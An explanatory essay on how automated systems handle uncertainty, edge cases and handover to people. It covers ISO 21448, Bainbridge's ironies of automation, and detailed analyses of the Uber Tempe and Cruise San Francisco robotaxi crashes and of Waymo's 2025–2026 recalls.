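# Designing automated systems around what they do not know and how they fail

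## Kinds of uncertainty, failure and handover

An automated system is a machine or program that does a task a person would otherwise do, such as steering a car, holding an airliner at its altitude, grading a photograph of a retina, or answering a question in writing. Its makers build and test it on situations they foresaw or had data about. In use, it also encounters other situations, and engineers call the ones they consider rare or outside normal use "edge cases". Designing for such situations draws on machine learning, where researchers try to measure how uncertain a model is; safety engineering, which classifies hazards and sets tests for them; and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Each field has its own vocabulary, and the terms do not correspond well across fields.

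Three everyday devices illustrate the basic distinctions. A phone's dictation program types a sentence and underlines one word as uncertain, so the user knows which word to check. A satnav directs a driver over a bridge that the council closed last month. Its map was right when the company drew it, but the device does not detect the error and gives the instruction exactly as it gives correct ones. A supermarket coin-counting machine, built to sort one country's coins by size and weight, takes in a foreign coin. It may drop the coin into a reject tray, if it has one, or credit the customer with whatever local coin weighs about the same.

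The machine was not designed to handle the foreign coin, and it may either reject the coin or give a wrong total that nobody notices. The wrong total is a silent failure, a failure that the system neither detects nor reports. Calling a machine "sure" means only that a number attached to its output is high, or that the output came without a warning.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Machine learning researchers divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation itself. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, describes it as inherent randomness in the process that generates the data, which more data of the same kind cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of each label y given an input x, such as a photograph. Someone who knew p(y|x) exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty about x, but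 would still have aleatoric uncertainty if the probability were split 60–40 between two labels.

The kind of uncertainty matters to a designer because the remedies differ. Suppose a camera detects a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van. The image doesn't show whether she will step out, and a million similar images would only give a better estimate of how likely she is to do so, so the sensible response is to slow the car. If the model is uncertain because it has seen very few images of people in snowstorms, the remedy is to collect more.

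*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the field's most-cited definition of epistemic uncertainty, from Kendall and Gal in 2017: "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". More samples of the sort a system already collects will reduce some ignorance, but some remains however many are added and disappears with one sample from elsewhere. A fleet that logs ten million miles in a city without trams collects no data on trams. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) similarly notes that theory guarantees that more data will reduce epistemic uncertainty only in the limit of infinite data, and only if the data cover the range of inputs.

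Aleatoric uncertainty is not fixed either. *JUCAL* notes that measuring an extra feature can reduce it (with a second camera on the far side of the van, for instance). According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often depends on the chosen model, because a richer model can resolve what a simpler one treats as noise. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes dropping the two terms and deriving measures of uncertainty from the decision at stake. That may well be right for researchers, but the old terms are still useful for system designers, provided they always ask where the data should come from when the advice is to get more.

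### Confidence and fixed labels

Many systems attach a confidence to each answer, a number between 0 and 1. A system is well calibrated if, for every confidence level c, the answers it gives at that level are correct with probability c. For example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A well-calibrated system can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Calibration is also specific to the cases on which it was measured, so a system that is well calibrated on daytime photographs may be poorly calibrated on photographs taken at night.

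It promises even less about an object that fits none of the labels. Take a program that sorts pictures of pets into cat, dog and rabbit. For each label k it computes a score z_k, and the usual last step, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The formula makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now a user uploads a picture of a fur hat, and the scores are 5 for rabbit, 1 for cat and 0 for dog. The formula gives rabbit about 98%. Scores of −5, −9 and −10 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. It therefore discards any sign in the scores that the picture fits none of the labels. The 98% means that rabbit is by far the best of the three labels, assuming that one of them is correct. Training doesn't correct this assumption, because every training picture showed a cat, a dog or a rabbit. Adding a fourth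 label, "other", helps to the extent that the makers gathered examples for it that resemble what users will later upload, and they may not have thought to include fur hats.

Developers often make the same assumption about whole environments. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use the term "closed-world assumption" for the belief that training data, test data and the data met in use all come from one distribution. They contrast this assumption with the operating domain, which engineers of self-driving cars call the operational design domain. In its road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) uses the latter term for the specific conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as the place, time and weather, and the state of the vehicle itself,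 including its speed.

Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector to illustrate three reasons a system may fail to recognise something. A Chinese sign lies outside the operating domain of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training images contained so few examples that the model may never have learned it. The model can also miss a sign because the developers tuned training for the best overall score, which left it unable to recognise that particular sign. The remedies are, respectively, to keep the car in Europe, collect more images and retrain the model. To the driver, however, all three failures look like a car ignoring a sign. Hodge and colleagues' review is largely a survey of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they acknowledge that recognising an exit from the operating domain is not simple in complex surroundings.

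### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise in cars even when the electronics work as built. An earlier standard, ISO 26262, already covered hazards from malfunctioning electronics. In one ISO 21448 example, an automatic emergency brake misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The standard calls the weakness in perception a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition.

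The standard then sorts driving scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether anyone knows about them. For the emergency brake, a stationary car ahead on a dry road is known and safe. Engineers have tested this case, and their job is to keep it working. The road sign is known and hazardous once somebody has reported it. Designers should then evaluate the risk and, if it is too high, modify the system or restrict its use. Anything else that might set off the brake, but that no engineer has yet seen do so, is unknown and hazardous. The remaining scenarios are unknown and safe because the brake handles them even though nobody has listed them. They need no repair, and they gradually become known through testing.

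The purpose of this classification is to address the unknown hazardous scenarios. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) observed that the standard's predecessor was novel in addressing them explicitly. Designers look for such scenarios by varying conditions systematically or at random, exploring real roads and running test fleets for long periods. Once they find one, it becomes a known hazardous scenario, which they fix like the others. They must argue statistically that the risk from those they do not find is low enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) repeats the standard's warning that, in a diagram of the four areas, the size of each area represents the number of scenarios, not the risk. Even one unknown scenario can occur often or cause deaths.

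*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of the statistical argument, in which an emergency braking system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Dividing the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year gives B, the average distance between collisions. If needless braking occurs at random at a constant rate of once per B kilometres, the chance of driving τ kilometres without it is exp(−τ/B), which falls to 5% when τ is about 3B. A test drive of about 3B without needless braking therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the system meets the requirement. Rarer, more serious events have a larger B and so require a longer test drive. Betschinske and colleagues report that the same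 derivation at higher levels of automation gives test distances too long to be feasible, and that none of the shortcuts they examined could fully replace road testing.

A clean test run, however long, only puts an upper limit on how often unknown hazards occur on the roads tested, at the time of testing. It does not reveal what the hazards are, and the limit assumes a constant rate, which a new road layout can change. The standard therefore also requires a process for monitoring vehicles after release.

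### When control passes to a person

Fallback is what a system does when it cannot continue normally. For cars, ISO describes it as a response by the driver or the system that either keeps the vehicle driving or brings it to a "minimal risk condition", a state that reduces risk when the trip cannot continue, such as being stopped at the roadside. Who performs the fallback depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road and must step in when needed. At Level 3, the system also watches the road, and the person need only be ready to respond within a suitable time. At Level 4, the system performs the fallback itself. Under the ISO definition, fallback follows a failure or the detection of an insufficiency or hazardous behaviour, so there is no fallback if neither the system nor the driver detects anything.

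Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic argument against relying on handover, or passing control to a person, to keep an automated system safe. The paper mainly concerns industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argues that designers regard human operators as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. They must also monitor the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

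Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After months of watching a screen, even an experienced operator may start to overshoot. The knowledge needed for diagnosis also fades, and it develops only through practice with feedback. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. A takeover also requires more skill than an ordinary shift because, almost by definition, something is already wrong when it happens.

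Operators also need to know what the process is doing before they take over. In manual plants, they might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to act at once can't do this and acts on minimal information. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens, so operators can't be expected to watch attentively all along. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Keeping a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

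Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. The readings stay steady until the controller can no longer compensate, and a person then has to take over the process at its worst, without having seen it decline. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" therefore recommends that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Its last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the largest investment in training people.

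Bainbridge's paper is short and conceptual, and reports no experiment. Some of the studies it cites favour automation. In a complex cockpit simulator, overall control was better with an autopilot, although manual control was better for a single control loop. Bainbridge did not want operators removed. She suggested some hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical, but admitted that no simulator can rehearse an unknown fault. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where failures develop within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Aircraft are a harder case because they cannot shut down in flight. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which returns to her argument, stresses that variability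 is an asset, which the designer in her story overlooks, and that few common human-factors solutions would work without it.

Two later terms name parts of what she described. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next; people lose it when they only watch a system do the work. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even against other evidence. It can lead to an action, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign, or to an omission, as when nobody checks for a problem because no alarm has sounded. The two problems create conflicting demands for a designer, because a more reliable system gives people better reason to trust it and less occasion to stay alert.

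Human-centred design here means deciding, as part of the design from the start, what the people in and around a system will see, know and be able to do when it fails. Engineers have methods for listing a system's failure modes (the specific ways it can go wrong) and their effects before they build it. They can then respond to a failure mode in four main ways.

Designers can narrow the operating domain, for example by not letting a car drive in snow. This works for weaknesses they already know about, but it makes the product less useful. They can give the system a fallback, which requires a detectable trigger and a safe state to go to. They can have the system hand over to a person, which includes declining to answer and passing the case on. Everything Bainbridge wrote about skill, attention and time then applies. Or they can show users the limits in a manual, in training or on a live display.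 ISO 21448 calls users' proper understanding of those limits essential to safety. But a live display of confidence is only as good as its calibration, and users who are busy or trust the system may not look at it.

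## Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023: two crashes that turned on a wrong label

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. In both cases the car's sensors had detected the person well before the impact. Uber's software repeatedly mislabeled Herzberg and predicted her path from those labels. Cruise's software mislabeled the collision and so chose the wrong fallback.

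### The last seconds in Tempe

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the first crash from the car's own data. Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a driving system that used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system would run only on routes Uber had mapped in advance. Uber allowed testing at up to 45 mph, by day or night, except in heavy rain or snow. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. On the night of the crash, the road was dry, the streetlights were on and the car was on a mapped route, so the crash happened inside the operating domain Uber had set.

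To predict how an object would move, the system first labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then gave the object a goal typical of its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Finally, the system combined the goal with the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history, to predict a path. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's way.

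The car was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was walking towards it from the left. The NTSB recorded these labels and predictions:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
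| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Whenever the label changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old label. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software then usually predicted that she was standing still. When a label lasted for a few tenths of a second, a new history began to build up, but the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle was heading along the lane, and she was walking across it. The discarded positions were evidence of her sideways movement. Discarding them would make sense if the sensors had picked up two different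 objects in turn, because joining their positions into one track would show a movement that never happened.

The system also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. It could still predict a crossing from their observed speed, but only while it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians, and it never labelled Herzberg as one. Uber knew that people crossed this way. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing mid-block, and operator training included practice with them. Under ISO 21448, which was published later, this would be a known hazardous scenario, and Uber had left the operator to handle it.

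### The one-second delay

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around an unknown stationary object to its right. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the system registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, above 5 m/s³.

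In an emergency the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take control. Uber told investigators that it introduced the delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car perform violent manoeuvres for no reason. The operator was the main safeguard at this point, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

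After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the delay was only part of the problem. When the emergency began, the car was about 70 feet from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. Braking at once, within both of Uber's limits, would have lowered the impact speed by only a few miles per hour, to about 35 mph, because the braking would have built up slowly. If Uber had also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, as it later did, the car would have hit her at about 25 mph.

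The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, but Uber's installation switched them off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own brake active and no reaction from the driver. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the brake would have worked. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also found on a test track that the standard car avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

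### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, where she had put the phone, and one glance lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

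The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The division had no safety department and no manager solely responsible for assessing the risk of road tests. Its cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, even though the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It gave the remaining operator a tablet that simplified the second person's job of logging events, but the driver now had to do that job.

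The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Visual Expert, a human-factors website, objects that the list leaves out the driving system itself, which failed to identify Herzberg and gave no useful warning. That is true of the statement of probable cause, but the report's findings do say that Uber failed to manage the risk from its system's limitations, and that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous. Visual Expert also argues that the software should have recognised that it was outside its operating domain. It was still inside the domain as Uber had defined it, so the criticism applies to the definition, which covered roads, speed and weather but not how people behave on those roads.

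The operator had driven the same loop 73 times with the system in control, and inattention under those conditions is the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described. The NTSB wrote that people are "very poor at this task" of monitoring automation for failures, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the probable cause was one person's failure to monitor. But the operator was also streaming a television show, which goes well beyond a lapse of vigilance.

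### San Francisco: a fallback that did harm

The Cruise car had no operator, and no passengers at the time of the crash. It was meant to perform its own fallback, and it did. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's dealings with regulators. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He worked from a redacted version of Exponent's findings, and his judgements about safety are his own, since both firms treated safety engineering as outside their scope.

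The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She landed in the Cruise car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The Cruise car sent its first braking command half a second after she landed and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its front left wheel ran over her, and it stopped with her underneath.

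After a collision, the software could leave the car where it was or move it out of traffic to a minimal risk condition. The choice depended on the type of collision, which the software determined from its tracking of objects just before impact. By then the car's body hid much of the woman from its lidar, and the software had located her wrongly. The collision detector registered a side impact, which called for pulling over, so the car moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. The car was already in the kerb lane, but an error in its map also contributed to the decision to pull over.

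The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body obstructed the front left wheel, which began to spin. The software treated the spinning as a loss of traction, a fault in the car's ability to move, and slowed the car to a stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that response, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

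Koopman reports that Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so this was a functional insufficiency in the sense of ISO 21448. The dragging also shows a weakness in treating a stop at the roadside as a safe state. A "minimal risk condition" is defined by where the car ends up, with no assurance that it gets there safely. Pulling over is sensible after another car clips a door, but in any particular case that depends on what the collision was. The car had to diagnose this just after the impact, when its information was at its worst.

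### Would a better classifier have been enough?

A steady and correct label would probably have helped Herzberg. If the system had labelled her as a pedestrian early and kept that label, it could have predicted her crossing from her speed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber replayed the crash data through software from September 2018. That version labelled her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before that time. But this was Uber's own test. The new software also differed in several ways, including keeping an object's tracking history when its label changed and allowing for pedestrians crossing mid-block, so the simulation can't show that a better classifier alone would have been enough.

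A designer could instead have the car slow for any persistent object in its path, whatever the object is. Read literally, this rule would have applied late in Tempe, about 1.5 seconds before impact, when Herzberg first entered the car's lane. The software did respond to the unknown object at that point, by planning to steer around it. Braking from that moment, at up to 7 m/s² and with the later jerk limit, would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 15 mph. Volvo's emergency brake, which could brake harder, came on at about the same time in simulations, and in most of them it slowed the car enough for Herzberg to walk clear.

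The rule works much better if it also covers objects moving towards the car's path, not just those already in it. This requires a record of each object's positions but no label. By 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg had crossed from the turning lanes into the lane beside the car. If the car had begun to slow then at a gentle 2 m/s², it would have reached the point of impact at about 23 mph instead of 39, and she would have had about another second to get out of the way. The car could also still have braked harder. Uber made roughly this change after the crash, when its software began using all of an object's earlier positions to predict its path, even if the label changed.

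When a system switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", that shows epistemic uncertainty, and a program can easily count the switches. Uber's software did not use this signal. Each new label replaced the old one, and the prediction based on it was as definite as any other.

The San Francisco crash gives less support to the idea that better labels would have prevented the first impact. The car began tracking the woman 38 seconds before it hit her. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported Exponent's finding that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both her and the Nissan. According to Koopman's timeline, however, the software dropped its track of her about 2 seconds before impact and picked her up only intermittently afterwards, though it last labelled her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before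 impact. The software did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her. Nearly 2 seconds before that collision, its predicted paths for the two were consistent with one, but the system did not check for collisions between other road users.

In San Francisco, the car finally braked because it detected "occupied space", meaning that something was in the road ahead, without a reliable label for it. A design that acts on an object without identifying it therefore worked, but too late. According to Exponent's analysis, as cited by Koopman, the car would have avoided the woman if it had started braking when she entered its lane, half a second earlier than it did.

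The rule's requirement that an object be "persistent" now causes a difficulty. Designers include it because false detections often vanish within moments. In Tempe the sensors had more than five seconds to confirm that something was there. In San Francisco the woman was in the lane for 0.78 seconds, and waiting for half a second of steady detection would have used up the time in which braking could have prevented contact. To help her, a rule would have had to apply earlier, for example by slowing the car beside anyone stranded in a traffic lane. Koopman argues that her stopping there, the Nissan's impact and its hard braking could each have served as a warning. He also notes that the car had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck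 and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's view that the car could not have predicted the accident. Both positions can be right, since slowing down near a stranded pedestrian doesn't require predicting exactly what will happen to her.

A simple rule looks like a better way to prevent the dragging than a more accurate classifier. A car that has just hit something it cannot identify would stay where it is until a person has checked. The car would need to detect the impact, but not whether it came from the front or the side. Koopman proposes at least requiring approval from remote staff before the car moves again. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

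### The cost of braking for anything

Rules like these make cars brake unnecessarily for plastic bags, reflections, or pedestrians who were going to stop at the kerb. Hard braking can injure passengers and cause rear-end collisions. Uber used its one-second delay to try to avoid unnecessary braking, and any replacement for the delay has to deal with the same problem.

The trade can be written down simply. Let p be the probability that a detected object is a real hazard, M the cost of failing to brake for a real one, and F the cost of braking for a false one. Assume for simplicity that braking always prevents the harm. Braking is then worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

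p > F / (F + M)

If hitting a person is 999 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the car should brake whenever p is above 0.1%. The number of needless stops then depends on how often doubtful objects appear. Suppose a car's sensors detect 1,000 of them a week, two of which are people. For each object, p is 0.2%, so the car brakes for all of them, and 998 of those stops are needless. Few people would ride in such a car, and its owner would soon look for a way to suppress the braking.

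Classifiers still matter under such a rule because better sensing reduces the number of doubtful objects. The car can also respond more mildly. Easing off the accelerator for a few seconds is far less disruptive than an emergency stop, so the car can do it at a much lower probability of danger and brake hard only when the evidence is stronger. Uber's system did nearly the opposite in Tempe. During the seconds when its label for Herzberg kept switching, it did not plan to slow for her, and once it registered an emergency, it suppressed braking until the crash was almost certain.

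Neither crash investigation measured the harm from false braking well. Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay, along with its other changes, had not increased hard braking for false emergencies. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, where false alarms are easier to avoid than on a 45 mph road. Uber's earlier records list 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say what caused those collisions, so they can't be counted as evidence that needless braking was common, although a car that brakes unpredictably would be expected to have crashes of this kind.

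A car that stays put after a collision blocks the road. Cruise had reason to care about this, because its cars had already caused conflict with San Francisco by obstructing emergency vehicles and adding to congestion. But collisions are rare compared with doubtful sensor readings, and once a pedestrian has disappeared from view just before an impact, the chance that she is under the car is no longer small, so checking is worth a few minutes of blocked traffic.

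### What became of the two programmes

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the Tempe crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on the short loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car, a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and Volvo's emergency brake switched on. Uber had solved the interference problem by changing the frequency of its own radars. In December 2020, it agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another self-driving vehicle developer.

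Cruise got into trouble as much for how it handled the crash as for the crash itself. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, accusing the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved off again with the woman beneath it. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) later filed with the state's public utilities regulator, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff had meant to let a full video show what had happened, but a poor internet connection probably disrupted it in three of the meetings, and they did not describe the dragging aloud.

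In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, that the software made cars try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after certain collisions, including one with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The company also dismissed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24%. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

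## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026: correcting one kind of road situation at a time

Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, has driven much further than Uber's programme or Cruise ever did. Its driving system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and by November 2026 it was providing more than half a million driverless trips a week. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five safety recalls, each for a kind of road situation that its cars had handled badly.

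In a recall notice, a manufacturer tells NHTSA that a product has a safety defect and explains how it will fix the defect. Waymo owns all its cars and can update their software remotely, so it sometimes finishes a repair before it files the notice. The notices give Waymo's own account of the causes.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Situation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school buses | New software, November 2025 |
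| 26E026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | Floods on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy pending at filing |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | New software, June 2026 |
| 26E086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; final remedy pending at filing |
| 26E087 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Officers directing traffic by hand | New software, September to November 2026 |

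### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the students getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency judged that similar incidents had probably already happened. Austin's school district later reported 19 such incidents, including one in which a student was still crossing the road.

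Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature that kept the car from obstructing "priority vehicles", including school buses. The feature had not caused this problem until an August 2025 software release changed how the system predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, a car that had detected a school bus and begun to yield sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The software had given more weight to not obstructing the bus than to waiting for it.

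The new release had not changed the car's instructions about school buses, so engineers testing only its intended improvements could easily have missed the problem. Waymo found it through field monitoring and an analysis of rising violations. It then changed the software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took precedence over waiting for a bus, and finished installing the update on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) that the cars were now better than human drivers at this task.

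The violations continued. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. This count doesn't show whether the rate of violations fell, because Waymo's cars had the defect for only about two months before the repair, while the period after it lasted almost a year, in which the fleet also grew. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is some evidence of improvement, although schools were closed for part of that time and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

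NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents. At least one had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car in Austin that stopped correctly for a school bus in January, then drove on after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. A repair that addressed only another cause of passing school buses would not have prevented this.

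### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". According to the company, the defect is that on faster roads a car may slow for such water but not stop.

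Waymo did not explain why the software worked this way. One possible reason is that stopping in a fast lane risks a rear-end collision, so a developer would want good evidence before allowing it. Slowing is milder and gives the sensors time to collect more evidence. But a camera captures only the surface of floodwater, which can look much the same over ten centimetres as over a metre, so a few more seconds may reveal little about its depth. A car that slows and then drives into deep water can still lose control. Slowing helps here only if the car then stops unless it has evidence that the road is passable.

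On the day of the event, Waymo narrowed the operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. These restrictions don't change what a car does when it meets deep water that nobody predicted. NHTSA accepted them as an interim measure and told the company to file an amended report describing a final remedy. In May, Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

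### Freeway construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway service to the public in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents from the following spring. In Phoenix, once on one day in April and five times on another, cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo concluded that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

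CBS News interviewed a passenger, Elliot Slade, whose car had driven through a construction zone in May. He said there were signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. He and his fiancée thought they were going to die.

The June update improved the detection of construction zones and, separately, gave them more weight against other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, which is useful because it works even when detection is uncertain. Waymo gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone, and it resumed freeway service from 25 June.

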